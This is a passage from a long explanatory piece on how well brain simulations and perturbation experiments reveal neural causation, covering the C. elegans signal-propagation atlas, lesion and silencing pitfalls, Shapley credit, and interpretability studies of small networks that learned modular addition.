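A machine-learning system would learn the translation from paired data. Researchers would stimulate a piece of tissue, apply drugs or alter its genes, and record how its synapses and cells respond. They would then image the same tissue with molecular labels. Kording and colleagues think useful results would probably require such pairs for hundreds of synapse classes and many cell types, each under several conditions. No suitable collection exists. FlyWire has no molecular labels. MICrONS combines structure with activity, but most data of this kind lack molecular measurements, recordings of electrical currents or interventions.

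Recording is slow, but the compiler would need recordings only to learn how the components behave. After that, researchers could apply it to images of circuits they had never recorded. Kording and colleagues argue that this approach takes advantage of imaging, which is improving faster than recording. The scale of electrical recordings doubles about every seven years, while they roughly estimate that the number of image points captured per dollar with one family of light microscopy methods rose a hundredfold between 2015 and 2024.

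They want the research community to agree on tests before anyone announces results, at three levels:

| Level | What the compiler should predict | Conditions kept out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapse | size and timing of the response to a spike, including its variability | new drugs and changes in transmitter release |
| Cell | how firing depends on input, and how it adapts | new cell types and drugs that alter ion channels |
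| Circuit | changes in firing rates and synchrony | new stimulation with light or through the senses |

They prefer to start with the retina, because its inputs are light, its outputs are spikes, and its cell types are well understood. They write that if the method cannot work even there, "the program fails". In *C. elegans*, they would test whether adding molecular information improves on predictions from the connectome alone. These demanding tests make the proposal much easier to judge than a promise to simulate a brain.

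The paper itself lists many possible problems. Fixed tissue shows the brain at one moment, but the strength of a synapse depends on recent activity and on neuromodulators. A receptor that appears in an image may not be working, and some important chemical states may be undetectable or disappear after death. A compiler trained on one species or brain region may fail in another. If a simulation goes wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the cause is a missing measurement or a bad model.

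Small errors in many parameters might also add up. Artificial neural networks often tolerate less precise connection strengths, but nobody knows whether brain simulations would. They might not, since changing *α* from 0.09 to 0.11 in the self-exciting neuron above turned amplification into runaway growth. Kording and colleagues therefore expect to adjust their models afterwards using larger-scale measurements, such as average activity. That would bring back some of the fitting the compiler was meant to reduce, but with far fewer possibilities.

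### What have the larger simulations predicted?

A simulation can pass three different tests. It can reproduce an animal's behaviour, predict the activity of the animal's neurons, or predict the result of a held-out perturbation, which is an intervention not used to fit the model. A model with the connection strengths of circuit A, from the table of invented neurons at the start, would reproduce circuit B's output perfectly but fail the other two tests.

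Predicting activity is a stricter test than reproducing behaviour, but a model with the wrong connections can still pass it. For example, a model might directly link two neurons that only share a common cause, an error that may also affect the Granger analysis of the 6502. Such a model could predict every recording but fail to predict what happens when someone silences one of the neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues mainly predicted activity, while Shiu and colleagues predicted the effects of many interventions, though usually only as a yes or no.

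The best-known attempt to simulate a piece of mammalian brain in detail was the Blue Brain Project. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in the cortex of a young rat. They had no connectome of the tissue, so they estimated the connections from the shapes and positions of the cells. They reported that the simulation reproduced a range of laboratory results without tuning, but reproducing published results is a weaker test than predicting new ones. Kording and colleagues argue that much of the project's visible output was modelling software, and that there were still few measurements that could show whether its parameters were right.

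A 2024 model of *C. elegans* by Zhao and colleagues joined a simulated nervous system to a simulated body in a virtual environment. The model worm zigzagged towards an attractive target, as real worms do. This result shows that the model can reproduce behaviour, but not that it can predict neural activity. The team used recorded activity to build the brain model, so a match with that activity would not count as a prediction. A harder test would be to stimulate single neurons and predict which others respond. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the worm's anatomical wiring did not predict these responses well, probably because some signals bypass the synapses.

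In 2025 a team led by Kuriyama simulated an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They presented it at a high-performance computing conference, and its main achievement was in that field. Kording and colleagues cite it as a reason to hope that computing power will not be the limit. But a simulation's size is not evidence that its parameters are right. There is still no connectome of a whole mouse cortex, so the team could not have copied the simulation's wiring from a real animal.

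In March 2026, a virtual fly set off a public argument about the difference between producing behaviour and predicting brain activity. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of the fly walking, grooming itself and looking for pieces of banana, next to a display of activity in a simulated brain. A couple of days later, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes a neuroscientist's reply that extraordinary claims need evidence, "not just cool visuals".

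The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), was much more cautious. It calls the fly a work in progress and a first step, and credits the connectome and the published models the team built on, including Lappalainen and colleagues'. Shiu had also joined the company by then. The underlying science was therefore respectable, but it did not support the word "uploaded", which suggests that the simulation had captured what was particular to one fly. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns of "Science by Press Release" and asks researchers to define their terms and measures of success. Kording and colleagues, who include Shiu, similarly cite news coverage of the claim as an example of how even interesting results meet legitimate doubt if nobody has set the tests in advance.

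The release of the male fly's connectome set off another round of demonstrations in September 2026. Because this map includes the nerve cord, modellers can connect a simulated brain to a virtual body more directly. People posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and *Beat Saber*, a game in which the player hits blocks in time to music. Mineault looked at the code where it was available and found most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator said it had been trained too heavily on one track and could not play others. In some other projects, people had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which Mineault thinks made the connectome "beside the point".

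The shuffling test that Shiu and colleagues ran on their taste circuit would be an easy way to check such a demonstration. If a virtual fly plays just as well after someone scrambles its connections and repeats the same training, its skill does not depend on the fly's wiring. If it plays much worse, the wiring matters, and the modeller could then publish predictions of how silencing particular neurons would change a real fly's behaviour before anyone runs the experiment.

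## What do perturbation experiments reveal, and when do they mislead?

A perturbation is a deliberate change to part of a system, such as silencing or stimulating a neuron, made to see what happens. Experimenters use perturbations to test models and, before they have a model, to find out which parts of a brain cause a behaviour. The results are easy to misread. Jonas and Kording's transistor lesions were accurate, yet they seemed to identify parts of a chip devoted to *Donkey Kong*. Results from living brains are even harder to interpret, because stopping one part can disturb others the experimenter never touched.

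### Why recordings alone cannot settle causes

Suppose three neurons, H, X and Y, are each on (1) or off (0) at every time step, and H switches at random. In a common-input circuit, H drives both X and Y, and its signal reaches X after one step and Y after two. In a chain, H drives X, and X drives Y one step later.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
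| H, in both circuits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X, in both circuits | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y, in both circuits | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y after silencing X, common input | | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y after silencing X, chain | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X predicts Y perfectly in both circuits but causes Y's activity only in the chain. If X occasionally misfired, an experimenter who recorded all three neurons could check whether Y copied the mistakes, but one who had missed H would not know which of X's signals were mistakes.

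Hidden inputs cause the same problem in real data. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* describes fitting a network model to recordings from the motor cortex. Networks with no connections among their neurons fitted about as well as networks with strong ones, as long as the modellers could choose different external inputs. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that unrecorded activity also distorts estimates of how strongly neurons affect one another, especially when the neurons are strongly coupled.

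Recording every neuron does not guarantee that a network's connections can be inferred correctly from its activity. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete simulated networks whose connections they knew, then tried to recover those connections from the activity. Even with unlimited data from every cell, sophisticated methods tended to report connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated.

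The cause was a mismatch between the real dynamics and the model that the method assumed. Suppose neuron W drives neurons X and Z, and each responds with the square of W's activity. When W is at 0, 1 or 2, both X and Z are at 0, 1 or 4. A method that fits only straight-line relationships can predict Z perfectly from X but not from W, so it will wrongly infer a connection from X to Z, even though no neuron is hidden and the data contain no noise. Some mismatch of this kind is inevitable with real neurons. Das and Fiete suggested that suppressing the network's activity from outside, to push it far from its usual state, might reduce the errors.

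A causal effect is the difference between what happens when someone imposes a change and what happens without it. For silencing X, it is

effect on Y = E[*Y* | do(*X* = 0)] − E[*Y*],

where E stands for an average and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If H is on half the time, the effect is ½ − ½ = 0 in the common-input circuit and 0 − ½ = −½ in the chain.

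Experimenters cannot observe the same trial both with and without a perturbation, so they compare averages over many trials. They also need to choose at random which trials to perturb. If they silenced a neuron only in the second half of each session, they could mistake the animal's fatigue for an effect of the silencing.

*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) argues that randomization matters more than the equipment. In a hypothetical example, an experimenter plays sounds from random positions to a marmoset, a small monkey, and records from its auditory system. Without manipulating the brain directly, the experimenter can show that the sound's position causes a neural response and affects the animal's choice, but not that the neural response causes the choice.

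The same limit applies when the experimenter does control neurons. Suppose light randomly changes the firing of cells in area A that connect to area B, and both B's activity and the animal's behaviour change. The experiment shows that the cells in A can influence both B and behaviour. The evidence that B contributes to the behaviour is still only correlational, because the cells in A may have affected behaviour through another route.

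### What the tools can target

Experimenters can choose among tools that differ greatly in precision.

| Method | What it can target | How long it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent lesion | a region, or a single cell in a small animal | permanently |
| Cooling | a region | minutes to hours |
| Drug injection | cells that the drug reaches and that have its receptor | minutes to hours |
| Chemogenetics | a genetically chosen cell type | minutes to hours |
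| Optogenetics | a genetically chosen cell type, where light reaches | milliseconds or longer |
| Two-photon stimulation | a single cell, or a chosen few | a fraction of a second |

In chemogenetics, researchers give chosen cells an artificial receptor and then a drug that acts on it. In optogenetics, they give cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, often one from a microbe. Light then makes the cells fire or suppresses their firing, depending on the protein. Ordinary light affects every cell in its path that has the protein. Two-photon stimulation is more selective because the protein has to absorb two low-energy photons almost at once, which rarely happens outside the beam's focus.

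Even when a perturbation is well aimed, its exact extent is uncertain. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the resulting trade-off for the auditory cortex. If the silenced area is too large, the experimenter may attribute to the target a deficit caused by silencing a neighbouring area. If it is too small, the part of the target that remains active may be enough to perform the task, and the target will seem unimportant. Electrical stimulation has a similar problem, since it can excite axons that only pass through the target.

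Experimenters also control the light or drug directly, but the neurons' firing only indirectly. For Jazayeri and Afraz, the strength of a causal claim about firing therefore depends on how reliably the tool controls that firing. Experimenters can check this by recording neural activity during the perturbation, but Watkins de Jong et al. (2023) point out that optogenetic studies often don't, or record only near the light. Studies that recorded more widely have found responses in untargeted neurons.

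### When either of two parts is enough

A precisely targeted lesion can also mislead. If either of two parts can produce a behaviour on its own, an experimenter who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Eye movements provide a real example. Two regions of a monkey's brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, destroying either region disrupts rapid eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting deficit. Jazayeri and Afraz describe something similar in the two halves of a mouse's premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Silencing a large area on one side did not affect how well the preparatory activity distinguished between movements, but silencing both sides disrupted it badly, even after the researchers accounted for the larger volume of silenced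 tissue.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings, gives credit in such cases. Let *v*(*S*) be the animal's performance when only the parts in the set *S* are working. With *n* parts in all, the credit for part *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The second bracket is the improvement from adding *i* to those parts. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result the average improvement over all possible orders of switching on the parts.

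When either A or B is enough, switching A on first raises performance from 0 to 1, and switching it on second adds nothing. The two orders have equal weight, so A's credit is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. B also gets ½.

| Working parts | Performance if either is enough | Performance if both are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | −1 |
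| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

In the right-hand column, the behaviour needs both parts, and each again gets ½ because a part now helps only when it comes second. The drawback of this fairness is that the Shapley values are identical for two very different arrangements, which only the separate lesion results can distinguish. A surgeon deciding whether it was safe to remove A would need to know which arrangement the patient had.

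The calculation requires the result for every set of parts. Laboratories could conceivably test all 45,451 pairs of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, but its 302 neurons form 2³⁰² possible sets, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to ever test.

Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders instead. A thousand orders would take about 300,000 tests in the worm. This sample would identify a neuron that often makes the difference, but would give poor estimates for minor contributors. If the behaviour were all-or-nothing and every neuron had equal credit, each would be decisive in only about three of the thousand orders.

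In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag tried such multi-site lesions on an artificial network that played an arcade game and was small enough to test thoroughly. They damaged its nodes and links first one at a time and then in combinations. The single lesions gave a biased picture of what each element contributed, and the combined lesions revealed contributions that the single ones had missed. The network was far simpler than any brain, so single lesions are unlikely to be more reliable in an animal.

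### When brief silencing and permanent damage disagree

Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard found by accident that two ways of disabling the same brain region can give opposite answers about whether a task depends on it, as Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* recounts. The researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the part of the motor cortex involved in paw movements, the rats could no longer do it. By the usual reasoning, the task needed that part of the cortex.

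One injection damaged a rat's cortex, so Ölveczky destroyed the area completely with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the damage. Other rats gave the same result. Making the cortical neurons fire with light disrupted the task, as the drug had, so the discrepancy was not peculiar to the drug.

The group then studied Nif, a region of the zebra finch brain that sends signals to HVC, which controls song. Briefly silencing Nif ruined the birds' songs, yet birds can sing after permanent damage to it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC's activity immediately. After a permanent lesion to Nif, HVC's activity recovered within days, and the song recovered with it.

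A hypothetical neuron shows how this can happen. It receives a song signal that varies between 0 and 4 and a steady input of 6 from another region, and it fires when the total exceeds 8, so it fires whenever the song signal exceeds 2. If an experimenter silences the steady input, the total never exceeds 4 and the neuron stops firing. Neurons can adjust their excitability when their activity stays too low. If this one gradually lowers its threshold to 2, it will fire at the same moments as before. The steady input carries no information about the song, but suddenly removing it stops the neuron from responding to the song until the threshold adjusts.

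Ölveczky concluded that a brief manipulation may show that a circuit can perform a function, but not that it normally does. In *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin, who was not involved in the work, told Williams that people could have suspected such effects at a distance but nobody had shown them so explicitly. Richard Mooney of Duke University advised researchers to be particularly cautious when using temporary methods to map circuits they know little about.

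However, recovery does not prove that a region was irrelevant. The argument about the rats assumes that a brain cannot shift a task to another circuit without practice. The finch result is more convincing, because the group measured the disturbance in HVC and its recovery. In a later experiment, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned to nearly their original form. Some of HVC's activity was still abnormal, so the circuit was apparently producing much the same song in a different way. The songs' recovery is therefore poor evidence that the muted cells had never mattered.

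Compensation can also begin at once. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues on mice that had learned to associate a place with cocaine. The researchers tagged the neurons in one part of the hippocampus that had been active in that place, about 6 per cent of the total, and silenced them with light. The mice lost their preference for the place, but other neurons that had been quiet became active and formed an alternative map of it, so the silencing did more than remove the tagged cells' activity.

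Brief silencing will therefore tend to exaggerate a region's role, and a lesion tested much later will tend to understate it. Comparing the two is more informative than using either alone, especially with recordings from downstream regions. If silencing disrupts activity in those regions and that activity recovers before the behaviour does, the silenced region may only have helped them function normally. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, attribute the difficulty to functions that are spread over large networks. In such a network, perturbing almost any region could disrupt others downstream.

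### Activity that the brain never produces

Stimulating neurons can put a brain into a state it would not reach by itself. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a straight diagonal line. If an experimenter drives one neuron to 10 spikes a second and leaves the other at 2, the point for their joint activity moves off the line. Jazayeri and Afraz use the term intrinsic manifold for the set of activity patterns that occur naturally during a task. For these two neurons the manifold is the line, and for thousands it is a more complicated shape.

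They compare the problem to a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms. Moving each atom in a cogwheel separately would wreck the wheel. To learn what the wheel does, the Martian should turn it as a whole, which preserves the natural pattern of atoms inside it but puts the wheel out of step with the rest of the clock. Similarly, an experimenter can impose a natural pattern of activity on one group of neurons at a random time, which breaks the group's usual relationship with the rest of the brain.

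In one example, researchers stimulated single cones, the colour-sensitive cells of the human eye, with spots of light smaller than any the eye normally receives. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen. The experiment was valuable because scientists already knew that colour vision depends on three kinds of cone. Someone who had begun by stimulating single cones might have missed that principle.

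Unnatural stimulation patterns make negative results especially hard to interpret. If stimulation has no effect, the neurons may be irrelevant, or they may be essential but respond only to a pattern that the experimenter did not produce. This problem weakens even double dissociations, which researchers usually regard as strong evidence. In these, stimulating cell type X changes one behaviour but not another, and stimulating type Y does the reverse. X could still contribute to the second behaviour through a pattern that the stimulation did not imitate.

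Jazayeri and Afraz propose recording natural patterns of neural activity first and then imposing patterns that resemble them. If the imposed patterns control the behaviour, the experimenter should try smaller groups of neurons until the control disappears. If they don't, the experimenter should include other neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz also recommend measuring more aspects of behaviour, because an animal that can only choose left or right reveals little about what a stimulus did to it.

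Current tools are usually too crude to reproduce a natural pattern, and random stimulation is unlikely to hit on one. If the natural patterns of 1,000 neurons vary along only 10 independent directions, a random push puts on average just 1 per cent of its squared size into those directions. Experimenters have done best where anatomy helped them:

- Neurons that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in a visual area called MT. Electrical stimulation of one cluster could therefore shift a monkey's judgement of which way something was moving.
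- Stimulating a rat's auditory cortex indiscriminately made it worse at a listening task. Stimulating only the cells that connect to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, pushed its choices in the direction that the cells' preferred pitch predicted.
- Cooling HVC in a songbird slowed the song without changing its overall structure, which suggests that HVC controls the timing.

This advice conflicts with the advice to disrupt a network in order to find its connections. If two neurons always fire together and both affect a third, natural patterns reveal only their combined effect, and the experimenter has to drive one without the other to separate them. Unnatural patterns are therefore often necessary for finding out how the components affect one another, although natural patterns are safer for finding out which activity an animal uses to control its behaviour. An effect measured in an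 unnatural state may differ in a natural one, so a model built from such measurements still needs testing on ordinary activity.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues carried out the most complete experiment of this kind, mapping how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. They engineered worms in which every neuron had a light-sensitive protein and a marker that glows when the cell is active. Coloured labels let them recognize the same neuron in different worms. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron, chosen in a mostly random order, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded how the others responded. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

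The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. It counts each direction separately, since A may affect B without B affecting A. In 1,310 pairs, or about 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many of the rest are undecided because they passed neither this test nor a separate one for showing that a signal did not get through.

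Randi and colleagues call the neuron pairs that passed "functionally connected". Kording had criticized causal readings of that term, but a causal reading is justified here because the team chose which neuron to activate. The signal may still have travelled through other cells, since the shortest route in the wiring diagram between functionally connected neurons was 2.1 steps on average.

Anatomy partly predicted the results. Neurons were more likely to respond to each other if they were directly wired, and less likely the longer the shortest route between them. Yet many directly wired pairs showed no reliable response. For a fairer comparison, the team used the connectome to build a simulation that took every route into account. It predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the data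 improved the predictions, but they still matched the measured responses poorly.

Some signals travelled outside the anatomical wiring. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release monoamines and neuropeptides, the chemicals that bypass synapses, and these worms' responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. RID strongly activated all three in normal worms, but their responses were weak or absent in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that passed the test for a connection in normal worms and the test for no connection in mutants.

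Bentley and colleagues had already mapped where such signals were possible. Surprisingly, some of these signals acted in less than a second, much like ordinary transmission at a synapse. Randi and colleagues note that such fast signaling may be less common in large brains, where the chemicals have further to travel.

In separate worms without the light-sensitive protein, the atlas also predicted correlations in spontaneous activity between neurons better than synapse counts or the simulation did. This is good evidence that the measured effects matter in unstimulated worms, though these worms were also immobilized.

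Even before the team switched on the light-sensitive protein, the engineered worms crawled at about 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. With the protein on, they slowed to 0.02. Responses also varied between trials and between worms, and sometimes even changed sign. If a neuron excited its partner in half the worms and inhibited it equally strongly in the others, the average would show no effect.

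Stimulating one neuron at a time can also miss inputs that single lesions would find. If a neuron responds only when two others fire together, stimulating either one alone will produce no response, although removing either would stop it. The reverse is true if one active input is enough, because single stimulation will then find both inputs and single lesions may find neither. To find the full set of interactions, researchers have to stimulate combinations of neurons.

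### A plan for the whole worm

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose measuring how the output of each of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* depends on all its inputs, including chemicals that bypass the synapses. They argue that modellers could then simulate the worm as engineers simulate a processor. They consider OpenWorm, an earlier simulation project, a step in the right direction that lacked the necessary data. Modellers could not recover the neurons' properties from behaviour or ordinary activity, because different combinations of properties can produce the same behaviour and activity (degeneracy).

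They suggest placing ten paralysed worms side by side under a fast microscope, using tiny channels of liquid to move the animals in and out automatically. Each worm would have the light-sensitive protein in a few random neurons, so a flash over the whole animal would activate only those. Aoki, Matsukura and colleagues (2018), in *Cellomics approach for high-throughput functional annotation of Caenorhabditis elegans neural network*, had already made a collection of such worms. If every neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making the protein, about 13 per cent of worms will have it in no neurons, 72 per cent in one to three, and the rest in more. The worms with none can serve as controls.

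Machine learning would then produce a model of each neuron, and modellers would connect the models to a simulated body and environment. To judge the result, Haspel and colleagues would compare perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, which would vary as real worms do, with a group of real worms. Both groups should respond alike to any stimulus or perturbation. The plan leaves out learning and other slow changes because it relies on recordings that last only minutes.

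They estimate the recording time with the formula

*T* = *c*² *K* Δ*t*₀.

Δ*t*₀ is the time needed to measure the effect of a single input, which Haspel and colleagues put at 10 seconds. *K* is the number of separate effects that determine a neuron's output. If a neuron has 30 inputs that simply add up, *K* is 30. But 30 inputs also form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, any of which might have a joint effect that adds to *K*. Haspel and colleagues use 10,000 for *K* but say that nobody knows the right number.

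The last quantity, *c*, measures how unevenly the inputs vary. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, their combined effect is easy to measure, but learning what each contributes takes a very long time. Random stimulation makes them vary separately, and Haspel and colleagues expect it to keep *c* at 3 or less. With *c* = 3, the total is 9 × 10,000 × 10 = 900,000 seconds. That is 250 hours, or a little over ten days, not the 250 days stated in their paper.

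The formula also shows how much perturbation helps. They write that in natural activity, the largest patterns of variation are often thousands of times bigger than the smallest. With a *c* of 1,000, the same calculation gives 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. In their simulations of 100 connected neurons, longer recordings also improved the predictions somewhat, but perturbations improved them far more.

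Haspel and colleagues suggest that 900 worms, each recorded for 1,000 seconds, would be enough, but this is probably too optimistic for the method they describe. If each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive, both neurons in a given pair will be light-sensitive in only 1 worm out of 22,500. A sample of 900 worms would therefore include only about 1 in 25 of the possible pairs. They say that one microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year, but even then each pair would appear only about twice, and most groups of three would never appear. Their hope of sampling all combinations of inputs therefore depends on using many microscopes, making more neurons light-sensitive in each worm, or most combinations not mattering.

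Several parts of the plan have since progressed. The atlas appeared a few months after the proposal, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists it and the engineered worms used to make it among the advances that have greatly expanded such experiments. Modellers have begun to check their simulations against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulated the neurons of a simulated movement circuit one at a time and compared the resulting map with the real one. In 2025, Boyden and Kording's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* again called for applying the new tools to entire brains, starting with the worm.

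In 2026 Haspel joined Kording and colleagues in proposing the compiler, which would estimate how neurons behave from molecular images, although the data to train it did not yet exist. Larger brains would need such estimates because direct measurement would take too long. A human cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs. Even with *c* at 3, Haspel and colleagues' formula implies that measuring the effects of those pairs on one neuron would take more than 140 years of recording.

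## What do artificial neural networks show when every connection is known?

Researchers who study artificial neural networks know from the start how every neuron responds to all its inputs, which nobody has yet measured in a worm. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, often called neurons, that multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, much as McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons did. People choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the units, and the training rule, but they do not write the method that the trained network ends up using. The training rule adjusts the weights bit by bit to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

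A trained network is therefore a middle case between the 6502 and a brain. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that people know the mathematics of such a network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can also measure, repeat and alter a network's training and internal operations. They cannot do this with a brain. If complete data were enough to understand a system, they should be enough to understand a trained network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what it would mean to understand a simulated network when its wiring, activity, learning rule and whole training history are known.

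### A network that learned to add

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus, much as the hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add with a modulus of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Their main network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in today's language models. A part called attention combines the two numbers, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the output gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, with the highest-scoring one taken as the network's answer.

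The team trained this network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training sums right but failed on the others, as if it had only memorized the answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

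cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

With only one circle, a small error could make the network choose the wrong answer, because the correct answer's neighbours on the circle score almost as well. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, but on the circle with *k* = 35 it scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

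The five cosine terms account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The team also tested the explanation by altering the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, they replaced the neuron's real output with a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

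These replacement tests are much stronger evidence than the transistor lesions on the 6502, because the explanation specified in advance what each altered part should do. However, the explanation covers 79 of the neurons poorly, and finding it took a great deal of manual work on a network that does only one job.

A much larger network, the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download, does something similar. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the model adds using several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, although the calendar repeats every 12 months.

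### A second method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. It requires multiplying one number's cosine by the other's, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the networks still learned to add perfectly, apparently by a different method that the researchers named the Pizza.

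Adding 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock shows the difference. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The Clock adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. Seen from the center of the circle, this point is in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees. The network can do the equivalent of this doubling with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily.

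The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the answers are 12 and 2. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For a single circle, the two methods give a possible answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

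Pizza: |cos *w*(*a* − *b*)/2| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor makes the Pizza's top score stand out less when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues based one test on this effect and also measured whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way.

| | Clock network | Pizza network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects (maximum 1) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
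| Variation in the correct answer's score that remains when *a* − *b* is fixed (maximum 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The team could move networks from one method to the other by adjusting how much the attention could vary. Both kinds of network got every sum right, so an observer who saw only the answers could not have told the methods apart. Only 34 per cent of the team's one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the team left the rest for later study.

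In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that the two methods are the same. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the signals entering each group. In both networks these signals formed the same filled disc, as expected if each network adds the two points. Tests on hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly identical results for the two architectures. The team concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally.

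*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single description for both, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions under which remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each circle likewise gives partial information about the answer, and together the circles identify it.

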